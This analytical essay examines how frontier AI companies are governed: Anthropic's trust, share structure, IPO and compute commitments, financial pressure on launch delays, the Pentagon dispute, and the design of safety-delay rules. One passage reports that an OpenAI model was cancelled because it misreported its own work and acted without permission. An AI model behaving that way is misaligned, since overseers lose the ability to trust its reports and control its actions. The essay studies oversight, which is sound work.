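Anthropic tried to settle who would control it before it needed the largest sums. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who had no financial interest in the company, and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They also received advance notice of certain major actions by the board.

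In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, Anthropic announced. With him, the Trust's appointees apparently held four of the seven seats. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it had the right to.

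Anthropic rearranged these powers when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. But the Trust elects only three directors outright, and other shareholders elect three, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must agree before anyone can appoint or remove that person.

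If the trustees believed a planned release was reckless, they could not forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could persuade their three directors to oppose the release, and replace any who refused. If the three directors elected by shareholders supported it, the seventh would decide, and the trustees could not remove that director without the founders' cooperation. The trustees would also have to learn of the plan in time to do this. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studied the filing, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on a dangerous release.

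The seven founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company they own. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic set aside 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, for a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company but cast just over half the votes on most matters. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares.

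Outside investors lost influence in this arrangement. Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes, and public shareholders can never have more than 49.9 percent of the vote, however many shares they buy. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, according to Fortune. However, loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, which required the Trust's own consent to convert its stock, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, the founders and employees acting together are the ones who can now overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock with votes on a few protected matters and no financial value.

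If that reading is right, the Trust is well protected against impatient investors but poorly against Anthropic's own people. This would suit a safety plan meant mainly to guard against pressure from investors. It would help less in the case that worries Davidson and his coauthors, where the danger is a small group at the top of a company, unless enough employees refused to go along.

The balance will shift again if founders leave. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, and directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. Public shareholders would gain influence over the seats the founders now fill but could not replace all those directors at once. The Trust's stock has no expiry date. The Trust's four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health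 organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed. Mowshowitz considers the group a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees might therefore be better at noticing a dishonest executive than a flawed safety test, though they can ask specialists for advice.

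The three companies differ in who owns them, who picks the directors and who could stop a launch that management wanted.

| Company | Main owners | Who chooses the directors | Who could stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At the 2025 recapitalization, the Foundation had about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47% | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Foundation's safety committee or the company's board |
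| Anthropic | Seven founders with roughly 10%, plus Google, Amazon, staff, a public benefit fund and public shareholders | The Trust chooses three, the founders' votes normally decide three, and the seventh needs both sides | A majority of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it | Alphabet | Alphabet's executives and board |

### Executives and staff with shares

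In testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, said his stake in the company was worth close to $30 billion, and Sutskever valued his at about $7 billion, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he has interests in companies that do business with it, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and about $25 million in the chipmaker Cerebras.

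Those holdings could give the two men different incentives. If a delayed model lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, Brockman would lose about $300 million on paper. Altman would lose nothing directly, but he could gain when OpenAI buys more electricity or chips from companies he partly owns. Nobody has shown that either man made a safety decision for these reasons. Given these sums, though, a board would want such decisions to go through someone without a financial stake, as OpenAI's old structure required when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

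At Anthropic, a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of that, which would leave about $4 billion. Other employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

Staff may feel freer to object or resign once they can sell their shares. While a company is private, a worried employee may keep quiet until the next chance to sell, and in November 2023 a pending sale gave OpenAI's staff a strong reason to want Altman back. An employee who can sell on any trading day has less need to protect a particular deal, and one who has sold some shares can better afford to resign. But the remaining 90 percent of their holding still matters a great deal, and its price now changes every minute. Departures from Anthropic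 over the next year will give a first indication of which effect is stronger.

### Computers ordered through 2045

Published estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments have nearly doubled in a few months, partly because they count different things. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information of up to $517 billion in agreements over the eleven months to August 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. By November 10 the company put all its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

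Anthropic's computing bills are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Its computing bills for the coming year are therefore slightly larger than its current annual revenue, even before salaries. The company acknowledged in its filing that it needs to grow to cover them: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

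Anthropic must pay Google about $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion even if it leaves the computers it rents idle, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). All three suppliers are also investors in Anthropic. Google's stake was worth about $135 billion in June, roughly 14 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. Suppliers this large seem likely to push for speed, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down.

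The contracts suggest that a delayed launch would cost Google's cloud business little in the short run, because Anthropic must pay for the computers even if they sit idle. Anthropic bears the financial risk of a delay, so its own finance staff have reason to worry about one even without pressure from Google. Google and Amazon would still lose as shareholders if Anthropic's value fell, and as suppliers if it could no longer pay.

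Most of Anthropic's business customers pay by usage and can leave with little or no notice, so the company has been encouraging them to sign multiyear contracts with minimum payments in return for lower prices, Kahn reported. The steadier revenue should help the company survive a delay. But customers who have committed for several years will probably expect better models during that time, and the sales staff who signed them will have an interest in the launch schedule.

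Dario Amodei has defended ordering computers so early. In December 2025 he said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows the demand, and that it plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if growth disappoints. A company that does plan this way has some room to slow down, because its budget already assumes slow growth. The amount of room depends on the forecast, and most of the $900.9 billion came after he said this.

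### Lost sales or lost funding

A delay can reduce a company's revenue and make investors less willing to fund its next round. These two pressures can differ greatly in size, as OpenAI's accounts show. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs on that measure were $20.9 billion.

If postponing a model that quarter had cost OpenAI 10 percent of its revenue and left its costs unchanged, its revenue would have been $9 billion and its loss $11.9 billion. The loss would have been $1 billion, or about 9 percent, larger than the $10.9 billion OpenAI had to cover anyway.

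The effect on fundraising could be much larger. AP's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in May. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would lose $43.6 billion in a year, which it could cover by selling new shares equal to about 5.1 percent of its existing value. If a delay frightened investors into valuing OpenAI 20 percent lower (an invented figure), it would have to sell shares equal to about 6.4 percent of that lower value to raise the same money. Existing owners would lose $170 billion on paper. Even a 1 percent fall in the valuation would cost them $8.5 billion, more than eight times the lost revenue.

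The calculation is rough, because an operating loss differs from the cash a company needs, and OpenAI can also borrow. But it suggests that the main financial pressure on OpenAI is the need to keep raising money. If so, a safety plan that compensated the company for lost sales would leave most of the problem unsolved. Investors' beliefs about the delay would matter more, and they might stay calm if they thought rivals would have to delay too.

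Anthropic, by contrast, had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter, Mowshowitz reports, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. If a delay cut Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent and left its costs unchanged, it would lose $1.7 billion in sales and roughly break even. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, which raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It could therefore easily afford one bad quarter, and probably several. A delay long enough to stop its growth would be far more serious, because its computing bills keep rising.

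Anthropic's share price could still fall after a single weak quarter. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, 34 percent above the offer price, and fell to about $95 by the afternoon. Investors clearly disagree about what the company is worth, so news of a delayed launch might move the price sharply. Public shareholders cannot vote to force a launch because the founders hold a majority of the votes. But a lower share price would affect decisions indirectly, by making the company's shares less attractive to recruits and its next sale of stock more expensive.

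There is little evidence yet of what the listing has changed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing to sound like a normal company, and notes that it made clear it would not slow frontier development on its own. The filing's wording is public, but the motive is his inference. Anthropic's leaders had called for an industry-wide slowdown before they filed, which is consistent with being reluctant to go first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the shares lower because a public benefit corporation must weigh other interests. Whether or not they did, the public offering was the largest in history.

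### Why owners might want caution

If one of Anthropic's models caused a catastrophe, the company's shares could become worthless, so its shareholders have a selfish reason to pay for careful testing. But shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a launch worth $30 billion to it, and the launch might cause a disaster that destroys the company and costs the world $5 trillion in all. Shareholders should oppose the launch if the chance of disaster is above 2 percent, since 2 percent of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion. If the company's $30 billion is the only benefit, the launch is a bad bet for the world at any chance above 0.6 percent. If the chance is between 0.6 and 2 percent, well-informed shareholders would favor the launch even though everyone else should want it stopped.

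Investors who own shares in several AI companies may be more patient. Microsoft has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it loses less than other shareholders when customers move from one to the other. Large funds that hold shares in most listed companies would suffer from a disaster anywhere in the economy. They might reasonably press all the AI companies to slow down together, although Anthropic's public shareholders could only try to persuade it. SoftBank made its later payments to OpenAI depend on a corporate restructuring, but it could have made them depend on a safety test.

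Listing also forces a company to disclose more. Outsiders learned the size of Anthropic's computing bills and the powers of its founders because it wanted to sell shares to the public. It must now publish regular accounts, and it can be sued if it misleads investors about a serious risk. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that this openness could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure, since many more people will be asking questions. But securities law protects investors, so it covers a failed safety test only if the failure matters to the share price. The law also gives executives a reason to word their statements about danger carefully, which may make some of them less informative.

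Public benefit status legally allows directors to choose safety over profit. Gadinis illustrated this with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Directors of an ordinary company who distrusted Musk would have found it very hard to reject an offer so far above their advisers' valuation, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the effect on the public. Delaware's courts will generally accept the balance such directors strike if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and do not choose something no sensible person would approve.

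The same deference protects directors who choose profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, so a member of the public who fears an Anthropic model has no claim under this law. But listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Delaware requires those who sue an unlisted public benefit corporation to own at least 2 percent of it, which would have been about $19 billion at Anthropic's June valuation. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. That is about 24,100 shares at the offer price, which could be held by a small group of worried former employees or by a hedge fund that thought the company was being too careful.

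## When the one-actor picture still predicts well

Directors, staff, safety reviewers and investors can want different things from a frontier AI company, and the company may still do exactly what a single actor would. Their disagreement matters to an outsider predicting the company's behavior only if it changes that behavior.

Users of the one-actor model also have to assume an aim for the company, and they choose different ones. Karnofsky's Magma wants to avoid catastrophe. A cynic would assume the company wants profit, and someone who studies powerful chief executives would assume it wants whatever the chief executive wants. The model could therefore predict a real company very well without supporting a plan written for Magma, because the real company may have a different aim.

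### Survival and profit

In 2024 some people worried about AI safety began to argue that AI developers are ordinary profit-seeking corporations and that outsiders should stop expecting them to act otherwise. Only large technology companies and the biggest investors can fund a developer at the frontier, and they have to justify the spending. They won't fund a model that its developer might shelve for altruistic reasons when a less scrupulous rival would use the same chips. So even a company founded on safety has to behave as if it wanted only profit, or it runs out of computing power and loses its influence.

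The argument doesn't assume that anyone is insincere. Employees leave if they object too strongly, and those who stay learn not to propose what their employer would never accept. Unusual corporate structures last until they get in the way of profit, and companies drop safety frameworks that become inconvenient. Technical safety research survives because customers also want reliable models that follow instructions.

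Later events fit this view fairly well. OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model without guaranteed safeguards, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. But OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the business after two attorneys general intervened, and SoftBank paid anyway. Investors also bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock although they can never outvote its founders. Backers seem to tolerate more than this view predicts, at least while a company is growing.

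The weak step in the argument is from survival to profit maximization. Competition eliminates companies that fall too far behind, but it doesn't force the survivors to take every profitable opportunity. Suppose a company can keep raising money as long as it stays within six months of the leader. If it is one month behind, it could spend several months on extra safety tests and still survive. A greedier company that skipped the tests could survive too. Anthropic has considerable freedom to make such choices because it makes an operating profit and has plenty of cash after its listing. OpenAI has less because it is still losing money, so the profit-seeker account should fit it better.

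OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence against the one-actor picture, because the model misreported its own work and went ahead without permission, and paying customers would have disliked both. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would cancel a model that customers loved and whose danger they would never notice.

Almost any precaution improves either a product or a reputation, so the profit-seeker account may be impossible to disprove unless its supporters say in advance which precautions companies will refuse. One plausible prediction is that companies will give safety researchers computing power more readily than time. Setting aside 5 percent of the chips slows everyone else slightly, while a long safety review delays a launch that the whole company is waiting for. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team suggests that companies may be unwilling to give up many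 chips either.

### Who picks the players

Authority could unify a divided company even without competition. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that Allison had made President Kennedy look far weaker than he was. Allison treated the people around the president as players with aims of their own. Krasner replied that their aims are not independent of the president's, because he chooses most of them, decides whom to listen to and influences their budgets. The players also did not reliably take the positions their jobs would suggest. The Secretary of Defense at first wanted a diplomatic response, and Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president rather than to any department. After a U-2 was shot down on October 27, ExCom decided to bomb an antiaircraft missile base in Cuba, but Kennedy overruled it.

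Krasner also doubted that the Air Force's mistaken estimate explained the blockade. Kennedy might have chosen a blockade even with a more accurate estimate. He had learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion to distrust military forecasts, and he didn't want anyone comparing him to the attackers of Pearl Harbor. He could also still order an air strike if a blockade failed.

Krasner made some concessions that matter for AI companies. A leader in a hurry may have to accept the options staff have ready, and one who isn't paying attention leaves departments free to follow their own policies. He also found Allison more convincing on how organizations carry out orders, because Kennedy gave the crisis virtually all his time and still couldn't fully control the Navy.

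Krasner's objection was partly moral. If "the machine" produces a bad policy, nobody is responsible for it, and leaders may find it convenient to seem ineffectual. A chief executive who blames a reckless launch on commercial pressure, or on a warning that never reached him, is using the same excuse. Krasner would answer that the chief executive chose the people who were supposed to pass on the warning.

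Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond asked why a president would bargain at all with people he appointed and can dismiss. They found two reasons in the older literature. Subordinates may have supporters outside the executive branch who can make trouble for him, or they may know things that he doesn't. Without one of these advantages, subordinates mostly have to do as he says.

They also separated disagreements about goals from disagreements about facts. People who want the same thing can argue bitterly about how to get it, but they have reason to try persuasion before bargaining. One frightening test result could lead an AI company's staff to agree if they differ mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, but probably not if they differ on how much danger is worth accepting for money.

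Bendor and Hammond thought Allison had never given the one-actor model a fair test, because his version assumed a decision-maker with complete information. A single actor who is unsure what its rivals will do, or what its own AI can do, may hesitate and reverse course even if it has no internal politics.

An organization can be more reliable than any of its parts. The US Navy, for example, had several teams work separately on a key component of its Polaris missile. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. So if three evaluation teams each have a 70 percent chance of noticing a dangerous ability, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will notice it. From outside, their company would look like one very good tester. But the teams would have to be independent, and someone would have to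 act even if only one team reported a danger.

### Founders, and Altman

Meta fits Krasner's picture well. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so no coalition of directors and investors can remove him. In 2025, unhappy with Meta's progress, he personally recruited researchers from rivals and put Alexandr Wang, an outsider, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for years and doubted the company's approach, left a few months later. The signature of Meta's chief scientist on *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do.

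Elon Musk has similar control at xAI. He merged it with his social network, X, in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in 2026. Control this strong weakens the profit-seeker account, because a founder whom investors can't dismiss is free to pursue unprofitable aims. The one-actor model still works at such a company, but it has to use the founder's aims. Any safety plan for the company therefore depends heavily on one person's opinion of the risk.

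Bendor and Hammond's question about why a superior would bargain with a subordinate also helps us understand OpenAI's 2023 crisis, if we treat Altman as the subordinate. The directors could dismiss him, but he had both of the advantages that force a superior to bargain. Microsoft and the investors supported him from outside, and the directors depended on his executives for information.

Since then Altman has become more like the president Krasner describes. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati have left, and Altman controls the release review. But he has no block of votes like Zuckerberg's, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, who can still dismiss him. Someone who treats "OpenAI" as another name for Altman will probably predict most launches correctly, but could be badly wrong about a fight over his job.

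Imposing an unpopular policy has drawbacks even for a dominant leader. In the formal model in *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020), a president's initiatives demotivate officials who care about policy and can push them to resign rather than take part in a policy they dislike. Authority also can't remove the bias in a leader's information. Schub, in *Informing the Leader*, argues that hurried leaders rely on specialized advisers, some of whom report on an adversary's military strength while others report on its politics, which is harder to assess. A chief executive likewise gets a fairly firm estimate of the sales a delay would lose and a vague estimate of the danger it would avert. That would tilt a company toward launching even if nobody in it disagreed.

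### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best recent example of a company acting as a single unit is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The undisputed facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

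Dario Amodei traded draft contract language with an under secretary, Emil Michael, for about three months. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from everyone who worked with the department. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

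Amodei (2026) refused to drop Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that AI could combine records the government may legally buy into a complete picture of anyone's life, and that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He pointed out that the department's two threats were contradictory, because it was treating Anthropic as a danger in one and Claude as essential in the other. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. DW reported that a Pentagon spokesman answered that the military had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract.

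On February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws. On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favor, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its own model. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, leaving Anthropic shut out of military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's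 job, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in late November.

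### What the refusal cost

By Quartz's account, the contract itself brought in at most $100 million a year, about 1 percent of Anthropic's $9 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cites the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that defense contracts were perhaps 5 percent of the business. The ban on contractors was the serious threat. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

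Instead, Anthropic's business grew. Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) found that revenue from business customers was still rising. By April, Anthropic put its annualized revenue at more than $30 billion. Most of that growth probably had little to do with the Pentagon.

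The refusal looks like good business in hindsight, but Amodei couldn't know how it would turn out. Suppose he thought there was an even chance that the government's response would cost Anthropic a fifth (both figures are invented) of its $9 billion in annual revenue. Including the lost contract, the expected loss would be about $1 billion a year. Refusing would then pay only if it raised revenue by about 11 percent, by attracting customers who admired the decision or keeping employees who would otherwise have quit. A profit-seeker could have believed that, but most would have signed. OpenAI, xAI and later Google did accept similar terms, as the profit-seeker account predicts. Anthropic's refusal is consistent with that account, but the account doesn't predict it.

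While the dispute was open, some skeptics expected Anthropic to give in, immediately or gradually, or the government to destroy it. Neither has happened so far. The skeptics were prepared to think better of the company if it lost the partnership at great cost and stayed at the frontier. It did lose the partnership and stay at the frontier, but without great cost, so they have reason to change their minds only a little.

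Anthropic also had an unusually easy time acting as one. Amodei took part in the negotiations himself, refusing required only that he not sign, and any employee could understand the two limits. If he had given in, some of his staff might well have resigned. His own convictions and pressure from his staff therefore both favored refusing, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. The refusal also didn't slow the training of the next model, so it is only weak evidence that Anthropic would hold back a finished one.

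The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the one-actor model can mislead. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's "leadership" had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Michael had treated one person's remark as the company's position, even though Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The Pentagon was no more united than Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here," and by April the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was reportedly using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

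### When AI does the work

In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, and nobody could have replaced them quickly. Such a threat is weaker if AI can do their jobs. Amodei said in October 2025 that Claude was already writing about 90 percent of the code on most of Anthropic's teams. At OpenAI, agents were producing more than three times as much as the human researchers in September 2026. Both figures come largely from the companies and measure the amount of work better than its importance, but they are evidence that the threat is weakening.

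The effect of AI agents on staff leverage depends on whether the agents can keep working without the staff. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and its agents produce three days of work for each day a researcher works, for a total of 400 days of work per calendar day. If 30 researchers quit and the agents continue without them, output falls to 370, a loss of 7.5 percent. Before the agents arrived, the same walkout would have cut output by 30 percent. But if each researcher directs an equal share of the agents and nobody else can take over, output falls to 280. That is again a 30 percent loss, and each departure now removes four days of work per calendar day instead of one.

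Amodei has argued for something like the second case. He said that a company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code may need just as many engineers, because they can concentrate on the hardest tenth and supervise the models. On this view, the remaining specialists become harder to replace as AI does more of the other work. A dozen of them could also agree on a demand more quickly than OpenAI's staff, who needed a weekend and a letter.

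The specialists' leverage has limits, though. Their chief executive can choose a dozen people far more carefully than 700, and can afford to pay each of them enormously. Their leverage also depends on what they do. A training run stops if the only people who can keep it going walk out, but it may go faster if the only people who can tell whether it is dangerous walk out. Automation could therefore leave engineers able to block a run while safety staff lose that power.

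AI systems trained to refuse certain requests might supply some of the missing resistance. The California court's order describes a small example from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to get the agency a usable model. That was sensible in this case, but it also shows that a company can remove a model's refusals when it wants to, which is easier than changing an employee's conscience.

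Most plans for transformative AI apply to the period when AI does most of the research. By then, a few leaders may be able to change a company's direction by decree, as Magma's can. The one-actor model would fit better than it did in 2023, but the company would have lost one of its main protections against leaders who are reckless or want power for themselves.

### Choosing a model

Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl that compared several models of how presidents and their subordinates make policy. It found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. In a company, too, it is useful to look first at how much attention the leaders are paying, along with how long the decision will take to unfold, how many people have to cooperate, and who holds the votes.

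| Circumstances | Model to start from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trend over several years at a company that depends on outside money | One-actor, with profit as the aim | A company that can't raise money drops out |
| A founder with most of the votes cares about the issue | One-actor, with the founder's aims | Nobody inside can overrule the founder |
| A contract or public statement that needs one signature | One-actor, with the chief executive's aims | Few other people have to cooperate |
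| A minor release, one of many that year | Routine | Leaders are busy, and staff repeat the last procedure |
| A decision that turns on test results from several teams | Routine | Leaders know only what the teams pass on |
| Split control, where the losers can quit, sue or find outside allies | Bargaining | The leader needs their consent |
| A crisis lasting a few days | Bargaining, among options that routines have prepared | Nobody has time to create new options |

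A single decision can move from one row to another over time. Suppose OpenAI's monitors flag strange behavior in its largest training run. Whether the run stops within the hour depends on the August rule and on whether the engineers follow it. If the run is still paused after a month, Altman will be deciding what to do, with his research leaders and perhaps the Foundation's safety committee pushing for different outcomes. After a year, the outcome would depend on whether investors were still willing to fund a company that had stopped while its rivals hadn't.

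## What a safety plan for a divided company would need to specify

Magma, the imaginary developer with a single aim, could follow the instruction "Delay release for three months to do more safety work" as written. At a real company, a dozen people would have to cooperate, and several could defeat the delay without openly opposing it. A manager could hold back the test result while asking for a second opinion. Finance staff could point out that nobody had budgeted for a quarter without the new product. The chief executive could start the delay and end it three weeks later, when a rival launched a better product.

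"More safety work" is just as vague. If safety researchers spend the three months waiting for chips, as the Superalignment team might have, the company will lose sales and learn little about its model.

A version for a company of several parties might look like this. The 90 days and the choice of posts are illustrative.

| Question | Rewritten step | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must learn of the danger? | Whoever finds a result above a preset danger level sends it the same day to the chief executive, the chair of the board's safety committee and an outside evaluator. Managers get copies but can't hold it back. | OpenAI's directors learned late that only one of three additions to GPT-4 had passed review. |
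| Who decides? | The result suspends the launch for 90 days without anyone's approval. | OpenAI's chief executive can launch while his reviewers are still deliberating. |
| Who can reverse the decision? | Only the full board, by a recorded vote, after hearing from the person who ran the test. | OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Altman within five days. |
| What work gets done? | The head of safety lists the tests and repairs on the first day, and gets the chips reserved for serving the new model. | Superalignment got a promise of chips but few of the chips. |
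| What do investors and rivals do? | Investors learn of the rule before they invest. Rivals learn which test the model failed, so they can run it too. | Altman's dismissal surprised OpenAI's investors, and some looked into suing. |
| What if key people resign? | Every post has a named deputy, and the 90 days keep running. Anyone who leaves can first report to the safety committee. Scheduled share sales go ahead. | A pending share sale gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Altman back quickly. |

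Sending a warning to more people makes it harder to suppress but more likely to leak. If each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of a leak is about 18 percent with ten recipients and 64 percent with fifty. A leak can help, as in *AI 2027*, where it brings in the government. But a leaked account of how a model assists with a weapon could cause the harm that the delay was meant to prevent. The warning could therefore name the test and the score, and leave the method with the team that ran the test.

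The rewritten step doesn't require rivals to stop. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to his staff three proposals for pacing AI that the industry had discussed, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be hard. A company that waited for that agreement might never delay anything. Telling rivals about the failed test reveals little, and a rival that finds the same fault has its own reason to wait.

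The company might still end the delay if hundreds of engineers threatened to resign over it. A fixed end date should help, because people are less likely to quit over a three-month wait than an open-ended one.

### Four signatures or one veto

Suppose the chief executive, the head of research, the head of product and the chair of the board must all agree to the delay, and each is 80 percent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. So the delay will probably not happen, even though each person is likely to agree to it.

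At another company, any one of three people can impose the delay alone, and each is 50 percent likely to do so. The launch proceeds on time only if all three hold back, which has a 12.5 percent chance (0.5³). The delay therefore happens about 88 percent of the time, more than twice as often as at the first company, even though these three people are each less likely to choose it.

Whether internal division protects or endangers the public depends on the company's default, meaning what it does when its people disagree. At the first company the default is to launch, so one person who opposes a delay is enough to put a dangerous model on the market. At the second the default is to wait, so one worried person is enough to hold the model back. If the first company instead required all four people to approve the launch rather than the delay, each would be 20 percent likely to approve, and the model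 would launch on schedule only 0.16 percent of the time.

A delay also has to last. If the first company reconsiders after one month and again after two, with a 20 percent chance of cancelling the delay each time, the chance that it both starts the delay and completes all three months falls to about 26 percent. This is why the plan suspends the launch for a fixed 90 days and allows only one way to end the suspension early.

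These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely when they own the same shares and read the same news about competitors. Suppose that each of the three people at the second company is 80 percent likely to impose a delay in a quiet quarter but 20 percent likely when a rival has just pulled ahead, and that both kinds of quarter are equally common. Each person is still 50 percent likely to act overall. But the chance that at least one of them acts is 99 percent in a quiet quarter and 49 percent when a rival has just pulled ahead, which averages 74 percent, compared with 88 percent if they decided independently. If the three always decided alike, the chance would be 50 percent, the same as if only one person had a veto.

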